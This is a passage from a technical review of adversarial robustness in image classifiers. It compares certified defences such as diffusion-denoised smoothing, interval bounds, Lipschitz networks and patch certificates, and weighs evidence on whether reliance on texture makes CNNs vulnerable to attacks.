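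The denoiser's mistakes still produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses gradients to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, and trains the classifier on the resulting images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to handle both the noise and the classification, without producing a denoised image.

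| ImageNet | Base classifier | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | Photographs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | CNN | 49% | 37% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Transformer | 71.1% | 54.3% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Transformer | 64.0% | 51.2% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Transformer | 74% | 64% | 100 |

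The figures in the last row are the highest, but they come from only 100 photographs and could easily be off by nine points. At a radius of 1.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 56%, close to the 53.0% that *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reached. The classifier also matters a great deal. When Lei and colleagues repeated Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller transformer, it scored 61.0% and 41.4%. The advantage of Lei and colleagues' own network is speed. It certified a photograph in 1 minute 41 seconds, even with ten times as many noisy copies, while the repeated method took almost four minutes.

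CNNs also benefit from denoising. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% at a radius of 1.0 with a 110-layer CNN. Cohen and colleagues had reached 22% with a CNN of the same depth.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues avoid most of the computation by running the network once and estimating the effect of noise from a linear approximation (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026). They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and argue that the certificates remain valid. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the error of the approximation. Since the gradients of a deep network can change greatly over short distances, these certificates need a separate argument that the approximation never overstates p_A.

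### Bounds calculated through the network

Other methods analyse the network's weights and need no sampling. An exact check determines whether any perturbation within the budget changes the answer, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Practical methods instead calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but is usually much wider than the true range.

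Interval bound propagation begins with a range for each pixel value, such as 0.4 to 0.6. If the ranges entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, the ranges leaving it have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where W is the layer's weights, b its constants, and |W| the weights without their signs. A ReLU then sets the negative part of each range to zero. If the correct class beats every other class throughout the final ranges, the image has a certificate. This works directly for L-infinity budgets.

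The ranges become too wide because the method treats related values as independent. Suppose two units both copy a pixel with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that such overestimates grow from layer to layer. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), ReLUs whose input range includes zero widen the ranges further, because the method must allow for each one being on or off.

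Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what it can learn. Cohen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which many filters shrank to zero under a related method.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. If the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by m, no perturbation with an L2 length below m/(L√2) can change the predicted class. With L = 1 and m = 0.9, this radius is about 0.64, and calculating it takes one run of the network.

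For an ordinary CNN, the only easy estimate of L is the product of the layers' constants. If each of twenty layers can at most double a change, the estimate is about a million, which makes the radius too small to be useful even if no actual perturbation grows nearly that much. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. These networks are less accurate because they cannot amplify faint differences between images into wide margins, even when those differences separate similar classes.

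Hu and colleagues proved that a convolutional filter acting on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Filters that combine channels can do more, but keeping them within the limit takes extra computation.

LipNeXt replaces convolution with shifts, which allowed Hu and colleagues to train a network with two billion weights. On ImageNet it reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. BRONet, a CNN from 2025 with only 86 million weights, came close with 40.7% certified accuracy, though it also trained on generated images. A second version of LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, far below the best smoothing results. The smoothing methods used large pretrained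 models, and their guarantees are only probabilistic, whereas LipNeXt's are certain.

### Certificates against patches

An attacker who pastes a patch onto an image can change the pixels under it by any amount, so a guarantee for small perturbations is of little use. Several defences instead limit how much of the network the patch can affect. *PatchGuard* (2020) and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) both do this with small receptive fields like those of BagNets.

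Suppose a network classifies a 224-by-224-pixel image using square fields 17 pixels wide, spaced eight pixels apart. This gives 26 by 26, or 676, local votes. A square patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most six fields in each direction, so it can corrupt at most 36 votes. At worst, all 36 switch from the correct class to one rival, which reduces the correct class's lead by 72. If that lead was more than 72 votes, no patch of that size can change the answer, whatever its content or position.

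This works only if the size of each vote is limited. If the network averaged unlimited scores, as the original BagNets do, one corrupted field could outweigh all the others. *DetectorGuard* (2021) clips each local score, while PatchGuard masks suspicious ones. *DetectorGuard* found clipping more suitable against several patches at once.

This guarantee does not hold for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its final units have receptive fields 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch anywhere could in theory affect all of them. Small receptive fields lower clean accuracy, however, as in the original BagNets.

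### Is local processing the weakness?

These defences are evidence against the view that CNNs are vulnerable because they process images locally. BagNets recognise textures well and contours poorly, but their small receptive fields make it possible to prove robustness to adversarial patches. A network that classified objects by their global shape would need wide receptive fields, so it would lose this guarantee.

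Small receptive fields give no such protection against a faint change to the whole image, because the attacker can then affect all 676 votes, and the size of the field does not limit how far each vote can move. Whether local processing helps therefore depends on what the attacker may change.

The choice of norm also affects whether texture is more fragile than shape. A faint fur pattern might differ from the average by four brightness levels across a whole 224×224-pixel image. Erasing it takes a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, while erasing an equally faint ear, 20 pixels wide and 20 high, takes only 0.54. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.0 could therefore remove the ear but not the fur, because the fur pattern repeats over many more pixels. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the attacker could remove both.

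## Experiments that change a network's reliance on texture

If reliance on texture makes CNNs vulnerable, a network that uses less texture should be harder to attack. Researchers have tested this by changing the training pictures, the network's layers or its input. Others have first made a network robust and then measured which cues it uses. Robust networks usually score as more shape-biased, but most networks made more shape-biased by other means are still easy to fool.

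### Training on stylised pictures

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The trained network has no filter or random step that could mask its gradient, so an attacker can use a standard white-box attack without adapting it.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, ran a short PGD attack on three ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet, one on Stylized-ImageNet and one on both. They limited the perturbations to 3/32 and 3/16. These limits must be L2 lengths, because an ordinary ResNet-50 would not keep 52% accuracy if PGD could change every value by 3/32 of the brightness range, or 24 levels. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, used universal perturbations of up to 10 levels to attack networks trained in the same three ways.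 The table combines the two studies, with clean accuracy taken from Co and colleagues.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 3/32 | PGD, budget 3/16 | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 52.1% | 34.7% | 7.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 39.6% | 25.5% | 7.7% |
| Both | 74.6% | 53.9% | 38.5% | 8.3% |

The network trained only on stylised pictures did worst under PGD. Its clean accuracy was lower, and at the smaller budget it also kept a smaller share of that accuracy, about 66%, compared with 68% for the ImageNet network and 72% for the network trained on both. The small gain from mixed training could come from the greater variety of pictures.

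The universal perturbations changed more than 90% of the labels on every network, including a fourth that Co and colleagues trained on both collections and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracies this close to zero could hide a difference that would appear at smaller budgets, but the most shape-biased network also had no advantage against PGD, where the budgets were far smaller. *PatchAttack* had similar results with visible textures, which reduced a stylised network's accuracy to 0.2%.

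Stylised training did change which perturbations worked. Patterns made for the other networks were less effective on the network trained only on stylised pictures, although patterns made for that network fooled it as easily as the other networks were fooled by theirs. Co and colleagues conclude that the training gave the network different vulnerable features. They also averaged the output probabilities of the three networks in the table, which raised the lowest accuracy under any of their patterns to 20.4%. However, they had made each pattern for a single network, and a pattern optimised against the average would be a fairer test.

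Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, had better results with semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. They divided street scenes into irregular cells and gave each cell the style of a different painting. Networks trained on these pictures kept up to 58% more of their accuracy under FGSM with budgets of 2 to 32 levels. FGSM takes only one step, so a network can resist it and still fail under PGD.

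Even in these results, more shape-biased networks were not always more robust. The networks with the highest shape bias had learned from pictures smoothed by edge-enhancing diffusion, which evens out surfaces but preserves outlines. They were the least robust, below even networks trained on unaltered scenes. Hamscher and colleagues measured shape bias partly on pictures smoothed in the same way, which inflates these networks' scores. But the CNNs trained on stylised scenes showed a similar mismatch. Those trained with a quarter or half of the cells stylised resisted FGSM best, although full stylisation produced a higher shape bias.

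### Switching off units that carry texture

*Defective Convolutional Networks* changes the network instead of the pictures. Before training, the researchers randomly choose units in the early layers and permanently set their outputs to zero. The gaps are meant to interrupt fine surface patterns while leaving enough units to trace an outline. The resulting ResNet-18 relied less on local detail. When the researchers cut ImageNet photographs into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffled the squares, it classified 9% correctly, compared with 20% for the standard network. On stylised pictures it scored 20%, and the standard network scored 15%.

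The paper's main claim is about transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, a defective WideResNet kept 88.4% accuracy on PGD examples made for another network, compared with 16.0% for a standard network and 86.0% for an adversarially trained one. The defective network's accuracy was much lower under white-box attacks and attacks from similar networks. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with 70% of the units in its early layers switched off. The attack rows count only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

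| CIFAR-10 | Standard | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Transfer from a standard ResNet-18, 16 levels | 6.0% | 78.2% |
| Transfer from another defective ResNet-18, 16 levels | Not applicable | 36.8% |
| White-box PGD, 2 levels | 23.8% | 49.0% |
| White-box PGD, 4 levels | 3.2% | 18.9% |
| White-box PGD, 8 levels | 0.02% | 2.9% |

The defective network looked robust mainly because the attacker had used a network with different weaknesses. Accuracy under attack fell by more than half when the attacker used another defective network as the source. Defective layers did improve robustness to white-box attacks at budgets of 2 and 4 levels, but hardly at all at the usual budget of 8. These attacks used ten steps or fewer, so stronger ones would probably reduce the gain. Combining defective layers with adversarial training gave 51.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with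 50.0% for adversarial training alone.

*Defective Convolutional Networks* argues that the white-box examples should perhaps not count, because they change the object's shape and may fool people too. In a small user study, each of the 13 participants chose the defective network's examples more often as the better match for the predicted label. However, the CIFAR-10 examples the paper shows had budgets of 16 or 32 levels, so they do not explain a failure rate of 97% at 8 levels, where an adversarially trained network still classifies about half the images correctly.

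Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, switch units off only during training, and choose them by how closely a patch resembles its surroundings. For a patch p, they estimate

I(p) = −log Σ exp( −‖p − p′‖² / 2h² ) + constant

where p′ runs over the patches in the neighbourhood, including p itself, and h sets how similar two patches must be to count as a match. The probability of dropping the corresponding unit is proportional to exp(−I(p)/T). Suppose the neighbourhood holds 25 patches and T is 1. A patch of even fur that matches all 25 is then 25 times more likely to be dropped than the corner of an eye that matches only itself. After this training, the researchers remove the dropout and fine-tune the network on ordinary pictures.

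Shi and colleagues report that networks trained with their dropout method are more robust to adversarial perturbations than their baselines, and that adding adversarial training improves robustness further. The gain from dropout may not come from less use of texture, because the method suppresses anything that repeats nearby, including blank sky, and preserves conspicuous stripes as well as eyes and outlines. It therefore separates predictable regions from distinctive ones, which only partly matches the difference between texture and shape.

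### Giving the network an edge map

In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) calls texture bias perhaps the main reason for adversarial examples and proposes giving the network the object's edges. The Canny detector, a standard edge-detection program, turns the image into a black and white edge map, which the network receives as an extra input channel. Borji trained the network adversarially and recomputed the edge map from each attacked image before classifying it. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD, with the same perturbation budget in training and testing.

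| Input | Clean, trained at 8 levels | Attacked, 8 levels | Clean, trained at 32 levels | Attacked, 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 80.7% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| Image and edges, with the attacker's edge map | 83.4% | 15.5% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Image and edges, with a recomputed edge map | 83.4% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 39.2% |

The last two rows describe the same network. The attack changed the edge map directly, as if it were an ordinary input, and the defence then discarded those changes by recomputing the edge map from the image. An attacker who knew about this step would change only the image, in ways that also altered the recomputed edges. The 66.1% figure therefore comes from an attack that was not adapted to the defence.

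Borji did try to adapt the attack to the Canny detector, which has no useful gradient because it outputs only edge or no edge. In one test, Borji replaced it with a learned edge detector that has a gradient and trained a new classifier on its output. FGSM and five-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels fooled this classifier completely, but the altered images mostly failed against the original Canny version. In a second test, on MNIST, a network learned to imitate Canny, and the altered images from this test also mostly failed against the original Canny version.

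Both tests were transfer attacks, because they used the substitute detector for the forward pass as well as the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had found this much less effective than running the real defence forward and approximating only the backward pass. Borji's result also has one of their warning signs, because a larger attack budget barely reduced accuracy. A classifier that used only Canny edges kept 25.9% accuracy at a budget of 8 levels and 25.3% at 32.

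Small changes to an image can remove edges. Suppose a detector marks an edge wherever neighbouring areas differ by at least 50 levels, and an ear differs from the background by 60. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can darken the lighter side and lighten the darker side, which reduces the difference to 44 and removes the edge. The success of attacks on the learned detector is therefore better evidence about shape than the failure of attacks on Canny, because it shows that a classifier that receives only edges can still be easy to fool.

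### Methods tested without gradient attacks

Several recent papers try to reduce texture bias but test the network on noise or blur rather than on gradient-based attacks. Girija's network has a side branch that classifies each training picture as unaltered, blurred, speckled with noise or changed in colour. Training reverses the gradient from this branch, so the main network learns features that make the alterations hard to tell apart. On cue-conflict pictures, 29.7% of the network's answers matched the texture, compared with 55.1% for a ResNet-50, and 29.8% matched the shape, compared with 19.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs from ten classes was less than one percentage point lower.

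With the strongest speckle noise, the new network named the shape in 48.1% of the cue-conflict pictures, compared with 34.9% for the ResNet-50. Training also included speckle noise, so this did not test an unfamiliar distortion. The result is even weaker evidence about attacks, because random noise is a poor substitute for a perturbation that follows the gradient.

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, trained a CNN to respond similarly to a picture and a blurred copy. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%. Another method, which makes the network's responses to pictures of the same class more alike, reached 69.1%. The researchers left measuring shape bias to future work, so it is unclear whether the training made the network rely more on shape.

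Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021) did almost the reverse, adding texture-based processing to a CNN. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, they inserted a module that imitates peripheral vision by resynthesising local texture within the network. Under PGD, the module significantly improved robustness for classifying scenes but not objects. Texture-based processing is therefore compatible with greater robustness, at least on the 20 scene classes they tested.

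### What adversarial training does to a network's cues

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares three standard CNNs with adversarially trained versions of the same designs. The training and test attacks both used seven steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 3. Each cell in the table gives the standard network's figure first and the robust network's second.

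| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet accuracy | 56.5%, 39.8% | 69.8%, 43.6% | 76.1%, 57.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.2%, 22.3% | 0.1%, 31.2% | 0.4%, 36.1% |
| Shape choices on cue-conflict pictures | 26.4%, 65.3% | 25.1%, 65.6% | 22.2%, 70.4% |
| Accuracy on shuffled squares | 34.6%, 16.9% | 49.7%, 31.2% | 58.0%, 34.5% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7%, 9.3% | 10.2%, 24.1% | 4.0%, 22.3% |
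| Accuracy on stylised pictures | 6.3%, 9.1% | 13.7%, 12.5% | 10.7%, 15.6% |
| Accuracy on common corruptions | 35.1%, 44.9% | 58.3%, 38.8% | 56.9%, 48.8% |

On average, shape choices rose from about 25% to 67% of the answers that matched either cue. The tests on altered photographs used only pictures whose originals both versions had classified correctly, so the robust networks' lower clean accuracy does not explain their larger drops in accuracy on shuffled squares. Utrera and colleagues found a similar shift in another adversarially trained ResNet-50, which classified 20.1% of stylised pictures correctly, while a standard one classified 11.4% correctly.

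Although adversarial training increased shape bias and resistance to PGD in these networks, only AlexNet became better at handling common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that shape bias itself improves robustness to such distortions, but greater shape bias did not reliably bring that benefit here.

Chen and colleagues then examined individual units using Network Dissection, which compares where a unit responds with regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap. Robust networks contained more texture detectors than standard ones, although fewer would be expected if adversarial training worked by removing texture. In GoogLeNet, the number of texture detectors rose by 34% and colour detectors by 102%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%.

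A network can use a texture detector to recognise shapes, because the label describes only what the unit responds to, and later layers determine how the network uses that response. One unit in the standard AlexNet responded most strongly to pictures with spiral patterns, but also to wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed some answers based on shape and some based on texture. Across the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture detector affected texture-based answers almost twice as much as shape-based ones. In the robust version, the two effects were about equal.

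The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet also had more texture and colour detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. Yet networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet were no more robust to PGD or universal perturbations, so a strong shape bias combined with simpler detectors is not enough for robustness.

Smoother filters are a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues measured total variation, which is low when neighbouring weights in a filter are similar. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. When they added mild noise to photographs, the noise passed through the standard AlexNet's first layer but hardly affected the robust one's. In ResNet-50, however, the average rose from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first-layer filters looked smoother. Smooth filters may help some networks resist perturbations,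 but adversarial training does not always produce them throughout a network.

The size of the shift towards shape also depends on the test. Burgert and colleagues question whether cue-conflict pictures isolate texture. Kim and colleagues tested contours and texture patches separately and found no significant change in preference across 12 adversarially trained networks. Contrast may explain the difference between tests. Style transfer often adds fine, faint surface detail to a clear outline, and a robust network should ignore faint detail of any kind. If so, it would favour shape in these pictures even without a general preference for shape.

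### Comparing many models

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for the same relationship across 118 models. They compared each model's accuracy under AutoAttack with its scores on 106 tests, which measured either similarity to biological vision or performance on difficult images. They kept the attack budgets small, between 0.25 and 1 brightness level, so that some undefended models would score above zero. Average scores predicted robustness poorly. For example, average similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness.

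Some of the strongest correlations with robustness came from cue-conflict tests, on which models score higher if they choose shape over texture. The paper's conclusion reverses the direction of the score by describing these as tests of a preference for texture over shape. Two other strong predictors of robustness measured how closely a model's responses to texture-like pictures resembled those of early visual areas in the brain. These are only correlations. If the collection included adversarially trained models, they would have scored high on both robustness and shape bias, and a few of them could account for much of the relationship.

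In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared shape bias and two measures of frequency use with performance on several kinds of test, including attacks with small budgets. They note that earlier studies found a correlation between adversarial training and shape bias, but write that better shape bias "seems not to be the cure".

### Do less texture-biased transformers resist attacks better?

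Vision transformers are another test of the argument because, according to *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022), many studies find them less texture-biased than CNNs. In Girija's comparison on cue-conflict pictures, 39.8% of a ViT-B/16's answers matched the texture, compared with 76.0% for the CNN VGG-16. Girija used pretrained ImageNet versions of both models, so differences in their training may account for part of this gap. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with modern training tolerated the loss of texture or local shape about as well as a ViT.

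Transformers' lower texture bias gives them no useful protection after ordinary training at the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget, where Ortega Caro and colleagues' attacks fooled every architecture almost every time. After adversarial training, transformers and CNNs of similar size were about two percentage points apart on ImageNet, a gap that could be due to chance. The leading transformer on ImageNet has no CNN counterpart with the same size and training data, so its lead is little evidence about the role of texture.

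Hamscher and colleagues trained a CNN and a transformer from scratch on the same street scenes, but at different image sizes. The transformer had a much higher shape bias and was somewhat more robust to common corruptions, scoring 32.5 compared with the CNN's 27.1. It was not consistently more robust to FGSM, and targeted attacks were more effective against it than untargeted ones. Replacing convolution with attention can therefore reduce texture bias without a comparable gain in robustness to attacks.

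### Three causal readings

Reliance on texture is probably not the main cause of the vulnerability. It would explain why robust networks choose shape more often, but then reducing texture bias by other means should also make a network robust. The networks trained on stylised pictures are strong evidence against this, since their shape bias rose greatly but their resistance to white-box attacks did not. Similarly, Stalder and colleagues' filter smoothed away fine surface detail but hardly improved robustness on its own. Texture could still contribute a little, as the defective network's gains at 2 and 4 levels suggest.

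According to a second reading, robust training changes both a network's robustness and its reliance on texture, and neither change causes the other. This fits the finding that stylised training does not produce robustness, and Kim and colleagues' finding that a network can become robust without a consistent change in the cues it uses. But it does not explain why adversarial training so often favours shape on cue-conflict pictures.

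The third reading attributes both properties to the use of faint local features, which are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Many of these features come from fine texture, so a network that uses them will often appear texture-biased, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. Adversarial training penalises the use of faint features, whether they come from texture, such as fur, or from shape, such as the edge of an ear. The trained network can still use strong textures, which is consistent with the additional texture detectors that Chen and colleagues found. Stylised training removes natural texture as a cue but does not discourage the use of faint shape features.

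Subramanian and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023. According to Hoak and colleagues' summary, Subramanian's group found that networks and people use different ranges of spatial frequency to recognise objects, and that this difference explains both shape bias and adversarial robustness. The third reading fits the evidence best, but most of that evidence comes from photographs, in which fine texture and faintness usually occur together.

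To separate them, researchers could make pictures in which either texture or shape identifies the class, but reverse the usual contrast so that texture is the strong cue and shape the faint one. For example, the stripes might differ by 100 brightness levels and the object might differ from its background by only 6. The researchers would then train one network normally and another adversarially with a budget of 8 levels, and compare their answers when the two cues conflict.

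If adversarial training moves the network towards texture, faintness explains the usual shift towards shape. If the network still moves towards shape, even though an attacker can erase the outline, the third reading is wrong. To test the first reading, the researchers would use a second set of pictures, with texture and shape at equal contrast. They would train one network on texture alone and another on shape alone, both with standard training, and attack them at several L-infinity budgets. If texture itself is the weakness, the texture network should fail at smaller budgets. If only faintness matters, the two networks should fail at about the same budget, provided that both cues are equally easy to learn and equally informative about the class.
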